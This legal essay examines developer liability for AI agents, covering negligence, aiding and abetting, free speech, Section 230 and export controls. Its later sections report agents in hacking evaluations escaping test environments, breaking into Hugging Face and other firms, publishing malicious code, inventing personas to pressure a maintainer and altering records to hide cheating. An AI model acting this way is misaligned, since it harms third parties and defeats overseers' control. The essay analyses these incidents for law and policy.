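Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures because they have the lowest total cost, $60 million. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced measures if it expected a jury to accept them as reasonable care, since it would then pay $50 million for them and owe no damages. But neither rule would lead a developer that cared only about liability to buy the comprehensive measures society needs, because they cost $200 million and its expected liability with no safety measures is $100 million. The example therefore gives limited support for negligence over strict liability, and is better evidence for Ramakrishnan's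 broader conclusion that lawsuits can't replace regulation before release.

His two examples are good reasons to reject a rule that would make providers pay for every misuse. They are less relevant to the clinic, because the tutor only taught and the email tool only sent messages, while the clinic's attacker used an agent that carried out the break-in from the provider's servers. A legislature could limit strict liability to cases in which a hosted agent itself enters a computer without permission and causes physical injury or damage. Ramakrishnan objects to rules based on dangerous capabilities because it is hard to say when the ability to find flaws in code becomes abnormally dangerous. A rule based on what the agent did would avoid that problem, because a court would have to decide only whether the agent broke in and whether anyone with authority had allowed it.

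Such a rule would still burden honest security testers, especially small firms and volunteers, who would have more trouble than large companies proving they had permission. The rule would matter only when the provider had taken reasonable care, since otherwise the victim could sue in negligence. The choice is therefore between leaving an injured patient without compensation after a well-disguised attack and charging all subscribers a little more to compensate her. Ramakrishnan's argument about lost benefits is a reason to keep the rule narrow, but not a strong reason to reject it.

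## Aiding and abetting, free speech and platform immunity

A victim can also sue the provider for *aiding and abetting*, which means helping the attacker commit the crime. This claim is attractive to the hacked clinic because courts apply the economic loss rule mainly to negligence and product claims. Breaking into a network and extorting its owner are intentional wrongs, and a victim can usually recover financial losses from anyone who commits them or knowingly helps. The clinic could therefore seek its whole $100,000 loss, but it would have to prove much more about what the provider knew and wanted.

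Providers have two defenses that could end such a suit before trial. They can argue that the First Amendment protects what a model writes, or that a 1996 statute protects online services from liability for other people's content.

### What counts as helping

The modern test for aiding and abetting comes from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch burgled houses around Washington, D.C., for years, and in 1980 he killed a doctor, Michael Halberstam, who had surprised him during a burglary. The woman Welch lived with kept the accounts and typed letters for his sales of stolen goods. A federal appeals court held her liable for the killing, although she had not been there or planned it. The plaintiff had to show that Welch committed a wrong, that the woman was generally aware of her role in something illegal, and that she knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help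 is substantial, courts consider the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relation to the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind and how long the help lasted.

The Supreme Court applied this test to technology companies in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023, summarized by Justia). In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal antiterrorism statute, alleging that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies, holding that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. The companies had treated the Islamic State much like any other user, and the family did not allege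 that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. The claim therefore rested on the companies' failure to act, which the Court called "passive nonfeasance".

The Court also said that strong evidence of help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge, and vice versa. The clinic has very strong evidence of help, because the agent carried out most of the break-in. But nobody at the company knew about the man, and even a lot of help can't make up for a complete lack of knowledge. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court required actual knowledge of the specific wrong, so the unread flag is poor evidence of aiding and abetting, though it is good evidence of negligence.

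The clinic could reply that the company chose not to know. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes the test for such *willful blindness* in patent cases. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness is not enough. A manager who told reviewers never to open flags on high-paying accounts would probably meet this test, but a company that had merely hired too few reviewers would not.

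*Taamneh* interprets one federal statute, so state courts may apply a different test to claims under their own law. But the Supreme Court drew its test from older tort cases. *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, suggests the ruling could clarify what aiding and abetting means wherever a statute leaves the term undefined.

### Selling to everyone on the same terms

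Mexico sued seven American gun makers in 2021, alleging that they had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying drug cartels. According to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw (2025), Mexico accused the makers of supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law and of refusing to adopt controls such as a ban on bulk sales. It also accused them of designing guns to appeal to cartels, including a pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

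In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that gun makers had aided illegal gun sales. Justice Elena Kagan had little doubt that some illegal sales take place and that the makers know it. But Mexico had not identified the dealers or any particular illegal sale, and the makers sold only to distributors, who supplied the dealers. Law-abiding customers also bought the guns that the cartels liked. Kagan wrote that a company aids a crime only if it takes part in it as something it wishes to bring about.

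An agent provider can use only part of this reasoning, because it usually deals with the attacker directly and its logs record the particular crime. But Kagan also doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on the same terms as everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting by itself. She contrasted *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company sold huge quantities of morphine to one doctor and also "actively stimulated" his purchases.

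The Court was even more protective of service providers in *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case decided in March 2026. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices of suspected illegal file sharing by its subscribers. Ochoa recounts that Cox gave subscribers thirteen strikes and closed only 32 accounts for repeat infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable for its subscribers' infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another basis for liability. In their view,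 a court can sometimes infer intent when a company knows that harm is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway.

*Cox* does not govern a tort suit over a cyberattack, but providers will cite it. Ochoa criticizes the majority for relying on a case about video recorders, whose manufacturer had no contact with buyers after the sale. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can learn that one of them is breaking the law. This criticism applies even more clearly to agents, because Cox only carried its subscribers' data, whereas the clinic's attacker rented a system that found the weak point and copied the files for him.

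### When the help is made for a criminal

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two criminal cases to explain when a business's help shows an intent to further crime. Employees of Backpage, a website full of prostitution ads, edited the ads to hide their purpose and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. Prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated government warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, while Backpage had built its business around people breaking the law and given detailed help that was useful mainly to them.

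An agent's help can be as detailed as Backpage's. It fits each command to the victim's network, and ChatGPT allegedly advised the Tumbler Ridge killer on how to evade its own safeguards. But people at Backpage decided to give that help. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) explains that US and English courts both look for a guilty mind in a human being before convicting a company. He discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system's conduct as its company's own, much as the law treats an employee's. If courts extended that idea to aiding and abetting, the clinic's case would be much stronger.

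Without such a change, the clinic needs evidence about the provider's staff. Suppose a reviewer reads the flag and tells a manager that the subscriber is extorting clinics. The manager keeps the account because it brings in $40,000 a month, and exempts it from the cyberattack filter so that nothing interrupts the work. The provider now knows of specific crimes, keeps assisting them and gives the criminal an exemption that ordinary customers don't get. A jury could reasonably infer that the provider meant to help.

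If the manager had left the account open on ordinary terms, the provider could still rely on *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. A court would have good reason to distinguish those cases, because a company that knowingly runs the next stage of a break-in does more than fail to stop someone else. But the Supreme Court has not yet made that distinction.

Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent. PBS reports that in April Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had advised the Florida State gunman. Slabe proposes a new offense that would avoid the need to prove intent. If a company's AI system caused harm above a set threshold, the company would be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions would have to cover AI that "materially" assists harm as well as AI that causes it. He bases the proposal on a British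 offense of failing to prevent fraud. The trial would then be about the company's safeguards, so the unread flag would matter a great deal.

### A murder manual and a mushroom guide

In 1993 a contract killer named James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Perry had followed a manual called *Hit Man*, and the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, which Paladin later settled. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court also thought a jury could infer that intent from the text, which gave detailed instructions to would-be killers and had little other use.

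Publishers without that intent usually win. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and needed liver transplants. An appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), another appeals court threw out a verdict for the family of a boy who had died after apparently imitating a dangerous sexual practice described in a magazine. The court relied on the constitutional rule that the state can punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to produce imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed.

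OpenAI is relying on the First Amendment in the Florida State suit and has made no concession like Paladin's. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the gunman's questions need not have raised alarms. Someone afraid of school shootings might also ask what would happen after a shooting at the university. If a company had to pay damages whenever a criminal used a true answer, it would have to withhold many answers from frightened students too.

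Joshi disputes the First Amendment defense, according to Law360. The defense is strongest against her complaint that ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busy. It is weaker against her complaint that OpenAI had no safeguard for sending months of conversations to a human reviewer, because that complaint is about what the company did with the information it had.

Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The free speech group FIRE urged a higher court to review the decision immediately. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado,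 had argued in the case that language models produce text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose.

That argument leaves out the people who read the text. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the reply that users have a right to receive information. If chatbot output had no protection, a government could order chatbots to describe marriage only in the way the government preferred. This is a good reason to give chatbot output some protection, but that protection need not extend to help with murder. *Rice* shows that human authors have no such protection when they intend to assist a killer.

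### Is a command on a victim's server speech?

An agent's commands are also text, and courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. An appeals court agreed that the code was speech, since programmers can read and learn from it, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A provider could use the first part of that ruling if its agent wrote code that demonstrated a software flaw, since security researchers publish such code to teach each other. The argument would be much less convincing if the agent had written the code to break into a particular clinic.

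When the agent runs a command on the clinic's server, the command copies the records even if nobody reads the command. A burglar who opens a voice-controlled lock by talking to it has also used words, but nobody would call the burglary a form of speech. The ransom note has a reader, but the First Amendment does not protect threats made to extort money. The provider would have a better free speech argument against a court order that stopped its model from discussing software flaws with anyone.

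### Whose words are they?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This immunity can apply even after a victim complains to the service. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted ads for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to act. A federal appeals court held that he could not sue AOL for being slow to remove the posts.

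A service loses this protection for content it helped create. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people looking for housing to state their sex and sexual orientation, and used the answers to match them. An appeals court held that the site could be liable for this because it had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content.

A model composes sentences that no user or website supplied, so its provider seems to be responsible for creating them. The provider can reply that the model learned from other people's writing and is responding to a user's request, much like a search engine. That reply is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page or an agent forwards a user's note, but weak when the model writes a new plan for an attack.

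In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a companion case to *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court declined to address the scope of Section 230 immunity, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases* explains. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested that Section 230 does not protect content an AI system generates. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that year to exclude generative AI from the immunity, but Congress did not pass it. Public reports up to early December 2026 show no amendment on this point and no appeals court ruling on whether the immunity covers a chatbot's answers.

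A provider that claims a model's answer as its own expression under the First Amendment can hardly also claim platform immunity on the ground that someone else provided the answer. It can avoid this contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information instead. A deployer has a somewhat better claim to the immunity because another company's model generated the text, but not if the deployer's own instructions to the model shaped the harmful part.

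None of this helps the provider much when an agent breaks into a server, because the clinic would be suing it for running a system that copied the clinic's records, not for publishing anything.

### The immunity Congress gave gun makers

Congress could still protect AI companies by statute, as it did gun makers after a wave of lawsuits by shooting victims and cities. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. One exception applies if the company knowingly violated a statute on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Mexico made its aiding-and-abetting claim to qualify for this exception, so it lost the whole suit when that claim failed.

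The exception has helped other victims. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 argued that the maker of the killer's rifle had marketed it in a way that broke Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let that claim proceed, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. But Thomas suggested in a separate opinion in Mexico's case that a victim may need an earlier court finding that the company was guilty of or liable for the violation, which would make the exception much harder to use.

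Jackson defended the act in another separate opinion, arguing that Congress wanted voters and legislators, rather than courts, to decide what gun companies must do. The weakness of this approach is that a company keeps its immunity even if it takes only the precautions the law requires. It does not have to monitor its dealers or make its guns harder to misuse. If Congress gave AI providers the same protection, the clinic's suit would probably fail because no statute on selling agents required anybody to read the flag. Congress demanded more of internet companies when it protected them from copyright claims, requiring them to adopt a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

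No comparable federal statute protects AI providers, so the plausible defenses depend on what the agent did for its user:

| What the agent did | Provider did not mean to help | Free speech | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave advice | Strong, unless staff knew of the plan and gave special help | Strong for ordinary facts, weak for instructions meant for criminals | Weak for text the model composed, better for quotations |
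| Wrote code that the user then ran | Strong, with the same exception | Plausible for code that demonstrates a flaw, weak for code aimed at a named victim | Weak, unless the user supplied the code |
| Ran commands on the victim's server | Strong if no employee knew, doubtful if one knew and the service continued | Very weak | Very weak |

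## When the agent attacks without being told to

Sometimes no malicious user is behind the attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then discovered that its agents had broken into three organizations during similar tests, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, caught agents trying to get malicious code into a real software project. The testers had told the agents to hack, but only as part of an exercise. The victims' claims are therefore against whoever started the agents, which removes several of the obstacles the hacked clinic faces.

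### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers. The other, a research prototype that it never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and relied on a sealed test environment instead.

In its later technical report, OpenAI says that the agents reached the internet on July 8 and began looking for the answers to their test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator-level access to part of its systems, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way, they took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used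 other people's accounts on several services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on July 16. The company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. To analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, the company first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers.

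OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to its agents. On July 20 OpenAI matched credentials the agents had collected to ones stolen from Hugging Face, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on July 21. For most of the five days between the two announcements, OpenAI apparently did not know its agents were responsible.

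OpenAI had received earlier warnings, however. Its technical report is much more revealing than the seven bullet points it published in late July, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the 23-page postmortem Hugging Face released alongside them. By late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. After another alert on June 27, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

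The report says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. It also says OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already used such monitoring on its internal coding agents but had not extended it to these tests.

### Anthropic's review and the British test

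OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of them had led to break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

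The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognized that the company was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One was at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. In its written reasoning, it had noted that its actions would be wrong on the real internet but concluded that the environment was simulated. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

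In the British test, the agents were supposed to have internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who decides what code the project accepts. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

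### A stronger negligence claim, with the same gap

The victims of these tests could prove most of a negligence case more easily than the clinic could. The victims don't need to show a special relationship, because the tester created the danger, and no criminal's decision comes between the test and the harm. The tester also can't argue that the attacker would have switched to another company's agent, because there would have been no attack without the test. *Dorset Yacht*, the English case about boys who escaped from custody while their guards slept, is a much closer precedent here than it is for misuse by a customer.

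The evidence that OpenAI was careless is strong. It restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had seized a server, though a jury might excuse it for missing a software flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic concedes that it could have checked for internet access beforehand and watched the runs as they happened. AISI concedes that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

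Hugging Face had to pay for an investigation, new credentials and rebuilt servers, but the economic loss rule, which limits tort claims for purely financial losses, may prevent it from recovering much of that money. Product liability doesn't help, because OpenAI never sold or distributed the prototype. Victims therefore have good reason to look for a statute that covers the cost of a break-in.

### Who intended the break-in?

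The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue, typically if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The Act counts the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in as a loss, which would include most of what Hugging Face spent. But the access has to be intentional, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers.

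In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a company could be liable anyway. They point to a clause about someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off while it has any connection to outside networks. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a graduate student's self-copying program spread further than he had planned and crashed computers across the country. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a driver sue over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged his car.

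These precedents don't solve the problem of intent. The clause requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must be intentional. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to its customers' cars, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside a test environment. Nor can anyone sue under the Act for the negligent design of software. OpenAI would say that a complaint about the environment's failure to contain the agents is a negligent design claim, and Hugging Face would have to answer that it was suing over how OpenAI ran the agents.

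The law professor Ryan Calo takes the opposite view from Cohen and colleagues. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says a criminal case is unlikely to succeed because the company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. He adds that it should be easier to prove that someone could have anticipated the next incident. That incident may already have happened, since AISI's agents misbehaved between July 25 and 28, days after OpenAI's announcement.

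A court could get around the problem by treating the agent's intention as the company's. Ramakrishnan argues that a system able to pursue ends in service of its goals can have the relevant kind of intention, whether or not it is conscious. OpenAI's agents would meet that test, because they used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. But this approach could make Anthropic liable for one model's intrusion and not the other's. Opus 4.7 intended to enter a company that it knew was real, while Mythos 5 took its targets for part of a simulation. Anthropic made the same mistake both times, so it is hard to see why its liability should depend on which model understood its situation better. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion.

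British law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do such harm.

The nonprofit LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law instead. Under that law, only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue directly, so LASST is using the state's Unfair Competition Law. Constantin reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

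The state law requires *knowing* access, so what OpenAI knew is especially important. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The warnings in May and June are good evidence that some employees knew agents were getting out, but they don't show that anyone knew the agents would enter Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

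### California's AB 316

LASST also cites California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as Civil Code section 1714.46. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

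The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow, and the July incidents show why. OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack through an unknown flaw. Anthropic could argue that Irregular was partly to blame. The law may change little in a negligence case, because a company that carelessly lets an unpredictable system loose was probably already liable.

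AB 316 probably doesn't stop OpenAI from denying that it knowingly entered Hugging Face's computers, which limits how much the law helps victims. The plaintiff has to prove knowledge, and a company that says she has failed to prove it is not raising a defense. LASST could reply that "we didn't know what our agents were doing" is the argument AB 316 forbids, in different words.

### Why an agent is not an employee

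Employers have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If this *vicarious liability* extended to AI agents, Hugging Face would not need to show that OpenAI was careless or intended anything. But the rule applies only when somebody else has committed a wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person that can commit one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, however unexpectedly they behave. LASST writes that OpenAI is "responsible for the conduct of its agents", but the law of agency does not yet recognize AI systems as agents.

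Some scholars, including Anat Lior, would extend the rule by analogy, and these incidents fit the analogy quite well. An employer is often liable even when an employee does the job in a way the employer has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable after its driver disobeyed written orders and blocked a rival's bus to win passengers. OpenAI's agents were also doing their assigned job by means OpenAI had tried to rule out.

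Ramakrishnan thinks the employment analogy fails too often to serve as a general rule. An agent sent to buy party supplies might defraud someone for reasons unrelated to the errand, which would put the fraud outside its "employment". It is also hard to say when a model has been careless. If an AI assistant running a house burns it down, a court has no obvious group of humans or machines to compare it with.

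Ramakrishnan also worries about incentives. Suppose a company could prevent more misuse by checking users' identities than by training its model to refuse. If it had to pay whenever the model was careless, it might choose the training anyway. He thinks courts should ask whether the company behaved reasonably, not whether the model did. These objections are weaker for break-ins, because a court can recognize a break-in without deciding how careful a model ought to be. Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability would be conceptually straightforward for intentional wrongs and would compensate some victims who get nothing under negligence law.

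### A duty and a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would rather change negligence law to help those victims. His first proposal, the wider duty of care, would make developers liable for purely financial losses if they carelessly released an agent whose actions would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did them. He argues that leading developers have promised governments to guard against such behavior, and that governments may have regulated them less as a result. A developer also creates the agent and its tendencies, whereas an employer only hires a person, yet New York's highest court allowed a claim against an employer for purely financial loss in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). In that case, an investment bank had allegedly failed to supervise an employee who defrauded outsiders, although it had reason to suspect him.

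In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, which is close to the Hugging Face case, a model keeps entering somebody's database without damaging anything, but the owner has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. The owner has little recourse under existing tort law. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent emails criticizing Intel to thousands of its staff, and the California Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass because it had not damaged the company's computers or impaired how they worked. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to define a new duty of care.

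A judge might object that Congress required intent and ruled out suits over negligent software design, so a negligence version of the Act would undo its choice. The objection is serious, but the bar covers only suits under the Act itself and leaves state courts free to develop their own tort law. The proposal would also need to cover both running and releasing an agent, since OpenAI never released the prototype. Ramakrishnan would probably agree, because he prefers negligence to product liability partly because it covers models that escape from testing.

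Ramakrishnan's second proposal, the malfunction rule, would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behavior alone, though the jury could still find for the company. The rule adapts the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, who did not have to show what the warehouse staff had done wrong. Ramakrishnan thinks people harmed by AI need similar help because many of the experts who could testify have worked for the leading companies or depend on them for access to models.

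Hugging Face could use both proposals. The agents did what a criminal hacker does, and the new duty would cover the cost of cleaning up after them. The malfunction rule would have been most useful in July, when the company knew little about the test. OpenAI's technical report has since given much better evidence of carelessness than any presumption could.

The results for Anthropic are mixed. Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real, which resembles a crime. But a human tester who sincerely believed that everything around him was simulated would not be a criminal, so the claim of the security company that Mythos 5 broke into might fail under the first proposal. Ramakrishnan's alternative version of the malfunction rule, based on the clear safety expectations of users and third parties, works better, since a company can surely expect other people to keep their tests out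 of its computers. But it would only help the company prove carelessness, which Anthropic has largely admitted. It would not help the company recover a purely financial loss.

Inventing people to get malicious code past a maintainer also looks like an intentional wrong, but in the British case the maintainer refused the code, so there is little or nothing to compensate. If the code had got through and damaged other people's systems, AISI would be a more natural defendant than Anthropic, because it ran the test and chose to allow internet access. Ramakrishnan suggests that nonprofit safety testers might deserve complete immunity. The same could arguably apply to a public institute, because its tests help protect everyone, but its victims would then have to sue a provider that had not controlled the run, or bear the loss themselves.

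### What the victims were told

| Victim | Who first detected the attack | When the tester gave notice | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | July 20, a week after the main intrusion | None |
| Three organizations in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, for at least two of them | July 27, about three months or more after the earliest break-in | None |
| GitHub and the users the agents contacted | The maintainer challenged the code, and AISI detected unusual traffic | Before AISI published its report | None |

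Anthropic identified all three break-ins on Friday, July 24, and sent notices the following Monday. The two organizations it reached had not noticed anything, and on July 30 it was still trying to reach the third. Although the weekend's delay was short compared with the months before it, a weekend is a long time for a company not to know that somebody has its credentials.

The law may not have required any of these notices. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but not to the victim. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth occurs when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe,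 outside a test designed to elicit that behavior. They thought the Hugging Face intrusion arguably did not qualify, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing.

OpenAI has since reported that its models sometimes tried to alter their records to hide their cheating. This strengthens the case that they used deception, although they were mostly trying to fool automated graders. It remains debatable whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

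Other laws don't fill the gap. State data breach laws generally make the company that held the stolen data notify the people affected, so that duty falls on Hugging Face, not OpenAI. Under section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, someone whose conduct has created a continuing risk must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if they were not at fault. That is a good basis for a duty to warn a hospital that an agent has left its equipment vulnerable. But the section covers only physical harm, so it would not obviously require a tester to tell a software company about stolen passwords.

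Without a duty to give notice, a company that investigates itself takes a legal risk. At least two of Anthropic's victims would probably never have known whom to sue if Anthropic had not searched its records. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for or disclose the harm they cause. Developers that stayed silent would then pay more, but only if somebody else discovered the harm.

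Hugging Face has asked for compensation without going to court. Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company requested $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents did, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27. OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to a program that offers OpenAI's models to security teams for defensive work. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive says he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Public reports up to early December describe no payments to victims or lawsuits by them.

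Public authorities have been more aggressive. In August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena as part of an investigation into OpenAI, after several states had jointly written to the company (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). That investigation and the suit by California's attorney general could lead to penalties or court orders against OpenAI, but neither is a claim for what Hugging Face spent responding to the break-in.

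## What export controls on dual-use goods offer as a model

Export controls make a seller responsible before the goods leave the warehouse, whereas lawsuits usually begin after somebody has been hurt. The controls apply to *dual-use* goods, such as lasers, chemicals and some software, which have both legitimate civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Governments don't want to ban these goods, because most buyers are honest, but they don't trust every buyer. The provider of a general-purpose agent has much the same problem with its subscribers.

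In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of these controls under the Export Administration Regulations. A seller who exports a listed item without a required license can face a civil penalty even if the mistake was innocent. For unlisted items, responsibility usually depends on what the seller knew. BIS defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

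### An order from an unknown buyer

Suppose a food wholesaler abroad emails a small American manufacturer and orders six industrial lasers. The manufacturer has never heard of the wholesaler.

1. **Item.** The manufacturer looks up the laser on the Commerce Control List. The entry and the destination country together show whether it needs a license, unless an exception applies.
2. **Buyer.** It compares the wholesaler's name with government lists, such as the Entity List of foreign companies and people who may receive certain goods only under license.
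3. **Use.** Even an unlisted laser needs a license if the manufacturer knows that it is meant for certain purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security names nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities among them.
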